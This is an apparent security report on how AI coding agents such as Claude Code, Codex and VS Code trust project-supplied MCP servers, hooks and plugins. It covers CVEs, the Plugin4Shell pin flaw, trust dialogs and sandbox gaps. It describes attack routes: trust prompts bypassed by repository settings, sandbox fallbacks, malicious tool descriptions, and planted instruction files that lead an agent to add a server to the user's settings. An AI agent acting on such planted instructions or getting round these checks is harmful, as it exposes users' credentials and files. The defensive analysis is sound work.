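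A changed hook now loses its approval automatically. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, this also applies to hooks that come with a plugin, so installing or enabling the plugin does not approve them. Hooks that an organisation deploys through managed settings are exempt, and a command-line option skips the review for automated runs where someone has already vetted the hooks. OpenAI has thus accepted repeated approval requests for hooks, the kind it resisted in its reply to Mindgard.

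The check does not cover MCP servers defined in a project, which were the main example in Mindgard's report on Codex. Datadog Security Labs found that such a server, when local, started as soon as a trusted project opened, before the first prompt and without a second review. They also found that Claude Code had no equivalent review for hooks. Their diagram of the tests, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, gives the Codex CLI version as 0.143.0.

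According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, Gemini CLI similarly treats a project hook as new and untrusted if its name or command changes, for example after the user fetches new code, and warns the user before running it.

### Comparing contents

Mindgard proposes tying approval to a file's contents instead of its path. It recommends SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. The same data always produces the same value, and nobody has a practical way to construct different data with the same value. The client can therefore detect any change to a file by comparing its current value with the one from when it was approved.

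When the user approves a configuration *c*, the client calculates its hash *H(c)* and stores it with the approval. At the next start, it calculates *H(c′)* from the files now on disk. If the hashes match, the approval still holds. If they differ, the client pauses, shows the user what changed, and asks again. If the user agrees, the client replaces the stored hash; otherwise, it refuses to start the changed server.

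A client can't show the user what changed if it stored only a hash, because the old text can't be recovered from it. It needs either its own copy of what the user approved or an earlier version from git. Mindgard suggests also showing who committed the change. That would help more with honest mistakes than with attacks, since git by default records whatever author name the committer supplies.

Deciding what to include in *c* is harder. Mindgard would hash the configuration files and everything they refer to, such as hook scripts. Codex hashes only a hook's definition, and Datadog points out that the contents of a script or program named in that definition can change without affecting the hash. In the tracker example, a definition-only check would detect a new launch command but not an edit to the program it starts.

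Following every reference closes only part of this gap, and it adds prompts. A program may still load other files as it runs or download a package each time it starts, and anything the hash does not cover can change without a new approval.

The client must also repeat the comparison whenever it rereads the configuration. If it checks only at startup but reloads settings during a session, it can load changes it hasn't checked. LangChain's agent repeats its trust decision on every reload.

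### When a tool's definition changes

A server can change the tools it offers the model without changing its launch command. If a user approves the tracker's reading tool in January, the approval is attached to the tool's name, and by March the tool with that name may have a different description and take different arguments.

The security company Trail of Bits addressed this in 2025 with mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between a client and an MCP server. On first connection, it asks the user to review the server's instructions and tool definitions and records the approved versions. On later connections, it compares what the server sends with that record and blocks anything that differs until the user has reviewed it. Because the comparison runs outside the client, it also works with clients that have no such check. If the server added a sentence to the description of the tracker's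 reading tool, the user would see the addition before the model could act on it.

This approach, known as trust on first use, cannot show that the first version was safe. If a user approves a malicious description at the outset, that description becomes the baseline for later comparisons. The comparison also covers only what the server discloses about its tools, so a server can keep every description identical while changing what its code does or returning planted instructions in a result.

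### Plugin4Shell and the unverified pin

Many users get hooks, MCP servers and instructions for the model bundled in plugins from online marketplaces. A plugin's name doesn't reliably identify its code, because the code can change with every update. AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, reported that 925 skills (packaged instructions and scripts for agents) had been hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

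The usual defence is to pin a plugin to one commit. A commit hash is a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of a repository, so a marketplace can review that snapshot and direct clients to install only that. Not every plugin is pinned. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had no version pinning or content hash, so users who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then on the repository's default branch.

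Pinning also failed where marketplaces did use it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had installed it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the client still reported the pinned version, even if the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin correctly. The code then ran with the user's privileges, without the user clicking anything.

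In Gemini CLI, the mistake came at a slightly later step. The client fetched the correct commit but could then write different code to disk (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The fix is the same in each case and takes about one line. After installing the code, the client checks which commit is on disk and stops unless it matches the pin.

Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, according to Constantin. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem for Copilot and Gemini CLI users, because it is the client that turns a pin into installed code. AIR has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, but the two vendors' fixes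 support its claim that the fault was in the clients.

Marketplace names can be ambiguous in the same way as server names. In November 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that users can no longer add a marketplace from a different source under the name of one that their organisation declares in managed settings. The client also uses the declared marketplace to reinstall any plugins it lists.

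## Which configuration files can switch tools on

A client reads server definitions, permission rules and approvals from several files, some written by the user and some supplied with the project. Even if it compares approvals precisely, it can therefore accept one from the wrong person. It needs rules for which files may turn a tool on and which file takes precedence when two conflict.

### Who can write each file

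As of late 2026, Anthropic documents four configuration scopes for Claude Code. The table lists them from highest precedence to lowest. Command-line options, which apply to one session, rank just below managed settings.

| Scope | Who can write it | Whom it applies to | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | The organisation's administrators | Everyone to whom the organisation deploys it | A system file, a device policy or Anthropic's admin console |
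| Local | The user, and Claude Code when it saves an approval | That user, in one project | Settings in a file inside the project; servers in a file in the user's home directory |
| Project | Anyone who can change the project | Everyone who opens a copy of it | Files inside the project, normally committed to git |
| User | The user | That user, in every project | Files in the user's home directory |

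When a setting has a single value, such as the choice of model, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranking file that sets it. A project's choice therefore overrides the user's general preference, but the user can change it back in the local file. For permission rules, Claude Code instead combines the lists from every file, and a deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other.

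If two scopes define a server with the same name, Claude Code uses only the higher scope's whole entry. Suppose a developer has a server called `tracker` in their user settings and opens a project that defines its own `tracker`. Once the project's server is approved, the agent connects to that one. Permission rules identify a server by name, so a rule the developer wrote for their own tracker would match the project's. To limit the damage, Claude Code warns the user when definitions with the same name point to different places. It also stores sign-ins separately for each address, so the developer would have to sign in again before the project's server could use their account.

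### Why teams commit tool configuration

A team that commits its server definitions gives every member the same tools without manual setup. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes similar reasons for sharing hooks, which can format each file after an edit or block changes to production files. Committing a setting is also often the only way for a developer to apply it in a Claude Code cloud session, which runs on a fresh clone of the repository on a different machine, without the user's own settings files.

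Teams can share a server definition without sharing passwords, because the definition can refer to an environment variable that each machine fills in with its own value. In a hostile project, the same feature could send a user's credentials to a server the attacker chooses. Claude Code therefore treats a set of well-known credential variables, including those for Anthropic and the major cloud providers, as empty when they appear in a remote server's address or headers. This protection depends on the variable's name, so Claude Code will still insert a secret that the user keeps in a variable outside the set, such as `API_KEY`.

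### Asking for permission and granting it

A project's files can define a server and also contain a setting that approves the project's servers. In an honest team, this setting saves each member from answering a prompt. But if the repository comes from a stranger, that stranger has both defined the server and approved it, so the approval shows only that they wanted the server to run, not that the user agreed to it.

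Restrictions from the same author carry much less risk. A deny rule can only block calls the agent could otherwise make, and an ask rule can only add a prompt, so neither gives the author new access. A hostile project could use restrictions to cause a nuisance or block a malware scanner, but not to start a program. An allow rule does give the author new access, because the user no longer sees the calls it covers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately but holds its allow rules, and its requests for access to further directories, until the user trusts the folder.

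This reasoning works only if restrictions accumulate, so that a project can tighten the user's rules but not loosen them. Permission lists meet that condition even when they include exemptions, because an exemption in a project's deny list affects only entries in the same file and leaves the user's and organisation's deny rules intact.

When a setting holds a single value, a repository can sometimes override a user's precaution. A user might turn off all hooks in their personal settings, but project settings outrank personal ones, so a repository can turn the hooks back on. Anthropic points this out in its advice on unattended runs and recommends disabling hooks on the command line, which outranks the project. For a few other settings, Claude Code accepts the stricter value from whichever file contains it. For example, if any file disables connectors from the user's Anthropic account, they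 stay disabled. Applying this rule to every security setting would remove the problem, but a team could then no longer relax a personal restriction that interfered with its work.

### Three flaws in Claude Code

A sound division between grants and restrictions still fails if the client acts on a project's settings before the user answers. Claude Code did this in three cases, each involving a different kind of setting.

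The first became public on 3 October 2025 as CVE-2025-59536. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) attributes it to a bug in the startup trust dialog that let a project's code run before the user accepted the dialog. The attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory. MITRE's record does not name the setting involved, but Donenfeld and Vanunu, who reported the flaw, trace it to settings that let a project approve its own servers. Claude Code started these servers while the trust dialog was still on screen. Check Point, their employer, calls this an inversion of control because authority passed from the user to the repository.

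Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111 by preventing project servers from starting before the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain. The same researchers had earlier reported a flaw in hooks, which has a separate advisory from August 2025. There, the user had accepted a dialog that didn't explain that hooks would run, so Anthropic made the warning clearer.

CVE-2026-21852, published on 21 January 2026, involved the network address to which Claude Code sends requests for the model, not a tool or an approval. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the client read this address from a project's settings and sent requests to it before showing the trust prompt. Those requests could include the user's API key, the secret that identifies their account to Anthropic. Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw, and Donenfeld and Vanunu report that the client now makes no such requests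 until the user has answered the trust prompt.

Check Point calls both flaws critical, but CVE-2025-59536 has an official severity score of 8.7 out of 10 (high) and CVE-2026-21852 has a score of 5.3 (medium). Check Point argues for a higher rating because Anthropic lets several keys share one workspace of files. In its test, one key was enough to read and change every file in the workspace, including those uploaded by other developers. This argument is convincing for a team with a shared workspace but weaker for a developer working alone, who would mainly face unexpected charges.

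The flaw also makes it harder to define what counts as a grant. An address looks like a preference, so a client that held back only explicit approvals would have applied it. Claude Code now applies most environment variables in a project's settings only after the user trusts the project, and does the same for allow rules and plugin marketplaces that the project declares.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-33068, concerned the permission mode in which a session starts. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), published on 19 March, explains that Claude Code read the mode from settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. If a project selected the mode that skips permission prompts, the client also skipped the trust dialog, and the session started in that mode without the user's agreement. The setting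 did not run code by itself, but it removed the prompts that might have stopped a later attack. The flaw scored 7.7 (high).

Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53 by correcting the order of events, but a project could still use this mode once the user had trusted the folder. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored the mode if it comes from project or local settings. Anthropic has not done the same for server approvals. As Adversa AI pointed out in its TrustFall research, a project can still authorise its own servers once the user accepts the dialog.

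### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a related flaw. AWS's 23 June bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes the first vulnerability as improper enforcement of a trust boundary. If a user opened a malicious workspace, the assistant could automatically execute commands from the project's configuration files. The flaw was in a component that AWS supplies with its plugins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio, so it affected all four.

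Accounts differ on what the user had to approve. The bulletin states that the user must first trust the workspace when prompted, but The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that a malicious server started with no prompt or consent step. The Hacker News (2026) mostly reconciles these accounts, citing a report by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, that there was no separate consent step for MCP servers. On that reading, the user trusted the folder, and the assistant treated that as permission to start a program. In the Claude Code flaws, by contrast, project settings either took effect before the user had answered the trust prompt or suppressed the prompt.

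The consequences could be serious because the server inherited the developer's AWS credentials. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April and Amazon patched it on 12 May, according to The Next Web. The assistant now flags an untrusted server and lets the developer reject its command before it runs. AWS fixed this flaw in version 1.65.0 of the shared component, but its bulletin recommends at least 1.69.0, which also fixes the second flaw, involving symbolic links that led outside the workspace.

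AWS had dealt with a similar problem in another product three months earlier. *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (AWS, 2026) reports that opening a malicious project directory in Kiro, AWS's AI coding editor, could run code in versions before 0.8.0. AWS advised users who could not upgrade to avoid opening untrusted projects.

### What a project's files can do now

In an untrusted folder, Claude Code ignores a repository's approval of the repository's own servers. It still accepts approvals from the user's home directory, managed settings or the command line, because a repository cannot write to any of them. It applies rejections from any source, including the project.

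Claude Code's git check on server approvals in a local settings file also covers the file's allow rules. The client waits for the user to trust the folder before applying those rules if git tracks the file or if the folder that contains the file is a symbolic link. A user's own file normally stays untracked because Claude Code adds it to the user's git ignore list the first time it writes the file.

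Developers do commit these files. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 public copies on GitHub that exposed passwords or keys. The finding mainly concerns leaked secrets, which Claude Code had saved as part of approved commands. But anyone who clones one of those repositories also receives another person's approvals, and without the git check the client would treat them as the new user's own.

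Claude Code usually waits for the user to trust the folder before it runs git to make this check, probably because the check could otherwise run the project's code before the user has trusted it. Anthropic warns in another context that running git in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks.

Codex has a simpler rule and skips project configuration in untrusted projects. Users can predict the result more easily, and the client does not have to classify each setting as a grant or a restriction. But Codex also skips the project's restrictions, so a team's rule against reading a secrets file, for example, would have no effect in a colleague's new copy of the project until the colleague trusted that copy.

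Claude Code's protections are weaker when nobody is present to answer its prompts. Anthropic states that non-interactive runs, sessions started through its development kit and most cloud sessions cannot show the prompt, so they load a project's servers without asking. An automated job that examines a stranger's contribution may therefore start a server that a developer at a terminal could have refused. Whoever sets up the job can reject particular servers by name or exclude the project's settings altogether. Exclusion is safer for an unfamiliar repository, because nobody can know in advance what names a stranger will use.

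### When the agent writes the entry itself

All these rules depend on where an entry is stored, and an agent that can edit files may be able to move it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes how a planted instruction file can lead a coding agent to act for an outsider, in one case by adding an MCP server to the user's settings. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the evidence of a real attack is the company's report that it stopped an agent on a customer's machine before any code ran, and the successful hijacks took place in the company's own tests.

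Project-level checks miss this because they examine only what the project supplies. Once the entry is in the user's settings, the client treats it like a server the user added deliberately and can load it in every project the user opens, even if the user refuses to trust the project's folder. The client has to either stop the agent from changing the settings file or apply a rule to all servers, regardless of which file defines them.

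### Allowlists and denylists for an organisation

Organisations can set such rules through managed settings. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server, and Anthropic does not audit the security of servers, even those it lists in its directory. An administrator can supply an allowlist of servers, a denylist, or both. These lists filter the servers that users, projects and plugins have configured, but do not install any.

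Before loading a server, Claude Code combines the entries from every scope into one allowlist and one denylist. It blocks any server that matches the denylist, and nothing can override that match. If an allowlist exists, the server must also match it. Without an allowlist, every remaining server loads.

Combining denylists is safe for the same reason that combining deny rules is. Combining allowlists means that a user, or an agent that had gained access to the user's settings, could add entries there and broaden what the organisation permits. Administrators can prevent this with an option that makes Claude Code accept allowlist entries only from managed settings. A similar option for permission rules does not affect the server lists, so if an administrator sets only that one, users can still add to the allowlist.

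The lists can identify a server by its name, launch command or network address. Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control, since a user can give any server the name `github`. A command entry must exactly match the configured command and all its arguments. Claude Code does not compare the accompanying environment variables, some of which change what a program loads at startup. An administrator who needs to lock these values too must define the server centrally. Address entries can use wildcards, so their protection depends on how narrowly the administrator writes the pattern.

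Entries in the organisation's allowlist may refer to environment variables, such as the path to a user's home directory. Since version 2.1.219, Claude Code has taken these values from an environment that project and user settings cannot alter. Otherwise, a project could change which program an entry permitted without editing the allowlist.

For stricter control, an organisation can deploy a file with a fixed set of servers. Claude Code then refuses servers that users add, including those from plugins, except for a few categories that the administrator can permit separately. Anthropic also lets organisations provide remote servers to everyone while still allowing users to add their own. Neither arrangement covers servers that run inside an application built on Claude Code, which bypass the allowlist and denylist, or connectors in the desktop app's local sessions, which administrators manage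 through a different console.

An allowlist that only administrators can change, and that identifies servers by command or address instead of by name, would block an unlisted server that an agent had added to the user's settings. It would not limit what the agent did with a listed server, because these lists allow or block whole servers.

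## What a user authorises by trusting a project folder

Most developers have no administrator to draw up a list of permitted servers. When they open a copied project, they often decide whether to allow its servers by answering a single question about whether to trust the whole folder.

Folder trust is a user's one-time confirmation that they trust a project folder. The idea is older than coding agents. VS Code added it in 2021 because an editor can run a project's code without a direct command from the user, for example when it formats a file on saving. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* describes the feature as letting users decide whether VS Code and its extensions may execute a project's code without their explicit approval.

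### Three permissions and one answer

Trusting a folder is different from approving a server or a tool call. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* also treats the last two as separate decisions. The user has different information for each of the three. A tool-call prompt can show the call's arguments, and a server prompt can show the launch command, but when a client asks about a folder, the user may know only where the project came from.

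One answer can nevertheless replace all three. Suppose the project in the running example defines the tracker server and includes a setting that approves it and an allow rule for its commenting tool. Once the developer trusts the folder, the client can start the server and let the agent post comments without asking the developer about either.

The server is the more urgent of the two risks, because the allow rule has no effect until the model requests the tool.

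A user's answer to a trust prompt can also cover more folders and programs than they had in mind. In VS Code and IBM's Bob, trust in a parent folder covers projects the user copies there later. Anthropic documents stricter rules for Claude Code, where trust in a folder does not extend to a separate git repository inside it, and trust in the user's home directory lasts only for the current session. VS Code shares each folder's trust status between its editor and its separate window for agents. GitHub (2026) announced in March that VS Code now included Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, with "trusted folder sync", which suggests that an answer in one program can apply in the other.

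### Four trust dialogs compared

In May 2026, Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, compared the trust dialogs of four terminal clients for the security company Adversa AI. In all four, a server defined by the project could start as soon as the user trusted the folder. The dialogs differed in how much they told the user first:

| Client | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
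| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Each client preselected the trusting answer, so a user who pressed Enter out of habit gave permission. Utevsky believes developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, but he did not measure this.

Gemini CLI's dialog was the most informative of the four, since it showed users that programs would start and how many. But its list of names was a weak basis for judging them, because the project's author chooses the names and can call a malicious server `linter`. Users would need at least the launch command to tell a malicious server from a useful one. Google was retiring Gemini CLI by September 2026.

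Claude Code's dialog had become less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's server file could execute code, and it let users trust everything, trust the folder but leave its servers off, or refuse. The version Utevsky tested read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and added that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

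Utevsky objects to the word "here", because a server can read files anywhere the user can. The loss of the middle answer matters at least as much, because the new dialog had no option for a developer who trusts a project enough to edit it with an agent but not enough to run its servers.

He also found that Claude Code showed a separate red warning, with "No, exit" preselected, if a project tried to turn on the mode that skips permission prompts. It showed no such warning for a project that approved its own servers, even though a malicious server can do harm without any action from the model. In the prompt-skipping mode, the model still has to choose a harmful action for harm to occur.

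According to Utevsky, Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an additional defence on one of them and did not show that the other lacked a boundary. This explains why the mode that skips prompts had a warning, but not why servers had none.

### Did the user agree?

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. As Utevsky presents the argument, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder, and the folder includes the configuration that defines the servers and may approve them. A user who answers yes has therefore consented to everything in the configuration, including starting its servers. On this view, the 2025 flaw violated the boundary because servers started before the user had answered, but the boundary is working as intended when a server starts afterwards.

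Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, so the published version of this argument comes from Adversa.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but he objects that the dialog did not say what would start, so the user's consent was not informed. This objection holds even if both of Anthropic's premises are true, because somebody can agree to a whole without agreeing to a part they did not know about. The dialog's wording made this likely because it asked where the project came from, and a developer could truthfully answer that they trusted a colleague's repository without knowing that it started programs.

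The best defence of Anthropic's position, which also applied to later changes, is that a server that starts automatically adds little risk for a developer who is about to run the project's code anyway. This defence doesn't cover people who open a project with no plans to run it. A developer might start an agent to find out whether unfamiliar code is safe, and the project's servers could then run before the agent had read any of it.

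Anthropic's argument justifies classifying the behaviour as intended, but it does not establish that users knew what they were authorising. Utevsky is confident that they did not, though his evidence is the dialog's text, not a study of how people read it.

He proposes that Claude Code ignore server approvals from any file inside a project, show a separate server dialog with refusal preselected, and ask about each new server by name. Each member of a team that wants shared servers would opt in once through their own settings.

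Storing approvals in a user's own settings could widen the problem, because those settings apply to every project. A general approval there would cover a stranger's servers too, and an approval by name would cover any stranger's server with the same name. It would be safer to store each answer outside the project, apply it only to that project, and tie it to the server's launch command.

### What Claude Code asks now

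By 31 October 2026, Anthropic had documented a more informative dialog that lists the allow rules a project would activate and the additional directories it would let the agent access, so the user can review them before answering. This meets Utevsky's objection for those two kinds of permission.

Anthropic does not include servers in the dialog's list, or in the fuller version shown when a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder. Since version 2.1.246, that fuller prompt has also listed the hooks and helper commands that the new folder's settings would activate. Servers instead require the same approval as when a session starts.

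According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November, Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses a project's servers. If the project defines the tracker server but doesn't approve it, the developer should see one question about the folder and another about the server. If the project also approves the tracker, the developer may see only the question about the folder, because trusting the folder can activate that approval.

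The separate question is therefore least dependable when the project comes from an attacker, which is when it matters most. An attacker has every reason to include the approval that makes the client skip the question, though an honest team may leave it out and let each member decide. The client also skips the question if the user starts the session in prompt-skipping mode and has permanently dismissed that mode's warning.

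Organisations can close this gap with managed settings that stop a project from approving its own servers. Utevsky recommends that individual developers also install a managed settings file. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company had not often seen secure managed configurations. Users without these settings have to read the project's server definitions before starting the client, as Utevsky also advises.

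### How VS Code merged two questions

VS Code has moved from separate trust prompts to a single one. As of 21 June 2026, users still had to confirm that they trusted a server when they added it to a project or changed its configuration, according to VS Code's guide to managing servers. The dialog linked to the server's configuration so that users could check it first. If they refused, the server did not start and the chat continued without its tools. VS Code skipped the dialog only when a user started the server directly from the configuration file.

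By 6 November, VS Code's documentation stated that project servers inherit folder trust, so the change happened between those two dates. The command that resets a user's decisions about servers no longer affects servers defined in a project. VS Code's security guide, as of early December, warns that a project's servers can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project, and advises users to check server commands, hooks and tasks before trusting it.

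Servers from other sources, such as the user's profile, can still trigger their own trust prompt. VS Code may therefore show more prompts for a server the user installed themselves than for one that came with somebody else's code.

On macOS and Linux, a project's configuration file can also remove the prompts for tool calls. If the file specifies that a local server runs in a sandbox, VS Code approves that server's tool calls automatically. The same file sets the paths the server may write to and the domains it may contact, so the project's author can avoid the prompts while also deciding how strict the sandbox is.

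However, VS Code improved the timing of the remaining question, whether to trust the folder. GitHub (2026) lists the change among the June releases, versions 1.123 to 1.127, as "Browse new folders safely first, then trust the folder when ready." A new folder now opens in Restricted Mode, which disables agents and tasks and limits other features that could run the project's code. A banner replaces the opening dialog. Users can read the server definitions in the editor before they decide, and there is no preselected answer that they could accept by pressing Enter.

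Visual Studio Code's post *Workspace Trust* (2021) describes early versions of the feature that started in Restricted Mode and delayed asking for trust until the last moment, because the team wanted to avoid an obtrusive dialog. The code editor Zed also opens every project in a restricted mode, on the grounds that a project's settings may start language servers or MCP servers.

Restricted Mode gives users time to investigate, but it doesn't show them which servers would start. The agent also doesn't work until they trust the folder, which gives them a reason not to wait. A developer who wants the agent to explain an unfamiliar project must first trust that project, which also allows its servers to start unless the developer disables them separately. A VS Code setting controls which servers start automatically when the user sends a message, but it doesn't stop a Copilot session from starting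 servers that the session manages itself.

### Runs with no user present

Many teams run agents inside automated builds, which test each proposed change on a separate machine. Nobody is there to answer a trust dialog, so the client must either refuse to use the project's tools or rely on a decision someone made earlier.

Some clients block tools in unattended runs until someone trusts the workspace. *Feature Request*, an undated user post on Cursor's forum, complains that Cursor's agent could not use any MCP tools in such runs until someone had done this through the interactive interface. Cursor may have changed this since. The user wanted a way around the requirement because it broke automated workflows, which shows the pressure on vendors to let unattended runs proceed without it.

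Claude Code treats an untrusted folder differently depending on how the user starts it. If a script launches a background session there, the command stops with an error, but an ordinary non-interactive run loads the project's servers without asking.

In those runs, Claude Code still skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning unless somebody has already trusted that exact folder. The project therefore cannot pre-approve calls to its tools, but the server that offers those tools is already running and can act without being called. Similarly, a setting that Anthropic added on 6 November denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person's answer, but it does not control which servers start.

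Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in automated builds, enabled project servers automatically. An outsider who proposed a change to a project could therefore make the build machine run a program that could read any credentials available to the job. He confirmed this in a repository that Adversa owned, where the program sent a dummy secret off the machine seconds after the build began.

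Anthropic's argument about consent cannot cover this case, because nobody was asked whether they trusted the folder. The closest thing to consent is the decision of the operator, the person who set up the job. But the operator made that decision before the outsider wrote the change, so they could not have reviewed the change.

The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which project settings the run will load. Anthropic documents several options for Claude Code:

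| Operator's choice | What it keeps out | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Load only the user's settings | The project's settings files and server definitions | The user's own settings and servers |
| Start in bare mode | The project's servers, hooks, plugins, skills, custom commands and subagents | Environment variables and some helper commands from the project's settings |
| Load only servers named for this run | All the project's servers | The project's other settings, including hooks |
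| Disable hooks for this run | Hooks | The project's servers |
| Reject servers by name | The named servers | Any server with a name the operator did not expect |

Excluding the project's settings remains safer when the code comes from strangers. An operator who needs particular tools can then choose which servers to supply for the run.

Utevsky's recommendations concern the job that runs Claude Code. He advises operators not to run it unattended on outsiders' proposed changes until someone has reviewed and merged them. Teams can also make the build fail whenever a proposed change adds or edits a server definition, so that a person must look at it first. In case these measures fail, he recommends keeping production credentials off any machine that runs the agent on unreviewed code.

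Precautions on an operator's own machine may not carry over to a hosted service. VS Code warns that local approvals and sandbox settings do not configure its unattended cloud automations. It advises operators to test each automation by hand first, restrict the tools it may use and the events that can start it, and, where appropriate, allow only people with write access to trigger a run. Someone without write access can then still propose a change but cannot start the agent on it.

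## What an approved server can reach on the machine and through its credentials

Reviewing a server carefully and approving only some of its tools limits what the client will ask the server to do, but not what the server's program can do. That depends on the program's rights on the machine and the credentials it holds. If the developer in the running example denies the tracker's deletion tool, the client will never call it, but the tracker's program may still hold a token that permits deletion and may be able to read every file the developer can.

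### The authority of a running server

A local server is an ordinary process. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reports that many MCP servers run as subprocesses of the agent, inherit its operating-system privileges and have no isolation. The tracker's program could therefore read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, as soon as it started and without a permission prompt.

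A tool call can also do more than its arguments suggest. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious server for Google Maps whose tool descriptions look harmless. When the agent asks for details of a place, the server contacts an attacker's address instead of Google's. A user who inspected the call would see only the place's identifier.

A remote server can access the user's accounts through the token the client attaches to each request and any tokens the server has obtained for other services. Many local servers hold a key for an outside service in addition to their rights on the machine.

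### Which processes the sandboxes cover

A sandbox can restrict access to the machine only for the processes it covers. As of late 2026, Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the model runs and any processes those commands start. Anthropic says local MCP servers and command hooks run outside it "with your full access". The sandbox is off by default, and turning it on limits what the agent's test command can reach but doesn't restrict the tracker server.

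Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox too. The file-reading tool can still open a file that the user has blocked for sandboxed commands, unless a permission rule forbids it.

Even a shell command can run outside the sandbox. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without sandboxing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. A user who wrote that rule to avoid interruptions may not have meant it to permit unsandboxed commands. Users and organisations can turn off both fallbacks.

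VS Code's sandbox coverage depends on configuration. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that in Copilot sessions with the default tools, the sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, and can also cover MCP servers that the session starts or manages. Turning on the sandbox does not block outbound network access, which the user has to restrict separately. VS Code can also sandbox individual local servers on macOS and Linux, but only if the user defines them in VS Code's own configuration format. The portable format that Copilot sessions read directly does not have this option.

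GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, has moved furthest towards sandboxing servers. The local sandbox preview that GitHub (2026) announced in June focused on shell commands. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* now lists a separate switch for MCP servers, which is on by default once the user enables the sandbox.

| Control | Main coverage | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Outside |
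| VS Code sandbox, Copilot sessions | Shell commands and the processes they start | Inside only if configured |
| Copilot CLI sandbox | Most commands and tools the agent runs | Inside by default, once the user enables the sandbox |
| Firewall for Copilot's coding agent | Network access of processes started through the shell tool | Outside |
| Codex sandbox | Commands that Codex runs | Not specified |

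GitHub states that the firewall does not apply to MCP servers or to processes from the agent's setup steps. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs such as git and test runners inherit the Codex sandbox when Codex runs them, but it does not mention MCP servers, so users cannot assume that a server runs inside the sandbox.

### One boundary or one for each server

Users can confine a server by running the whole client in an isolated environment. Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime for sessions that skip permission prompts, because all three also isolate servers and hooks. The runtime, a research preview, applies the same kind of restrictions as the shell sandbox to an entire process. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating-system kernel.

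A shared boundary protects the rest of the machine from the session but leaves the session's contents exposed to the servers. The tracker could still read the project's source code and send it to any address the boundary permits. Anthropic acknowledges that any setup with outbound network access can leak data the agent can read.

A confined session can also affect later ones. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration directory, so the user has to set the runtime to allow it. Anthropic warns that a session with this access could leave behind hooks, permission rules or servers that take effect without confinement the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The runtime protects the project's server file automatically, but the user must block the other sensitive paths. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch and does not cover files that the session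 creates later, such as those in a newly cloned repository.

A separate boundary for each server can be much tighter than one around the whole agent, because a server usually needs less access. A map server, for example, may need one web address and no files. Anthropic's runtime can wrap a single server in its own boundary, and VS Code has an option to do the same for individual servers.

VS Code automatically approves a sandboxed server's tool calls on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. That reasoning holds for effects on the local machine but not for effects elsewhere. If the developer restricts the tracker server to the tracker's domain and denies it access to the SSH key folder, the server can no longer read the developer's keys. It can still delete issues, because deletion requires only the permitted domain and the token, and the client no longer prompts the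 developer before the call. VS Code's security guide warns that access to an allowed service can permit writes and deployments as well as reads.

### AgentBound's policies for individual servers

AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, gives each server a written policy and a container that enforces it. The policy, called a manifest, lists general capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, making network connections or reading environment variables. The researchers adapted this vocabulary from Android app permissions for desktop computers.

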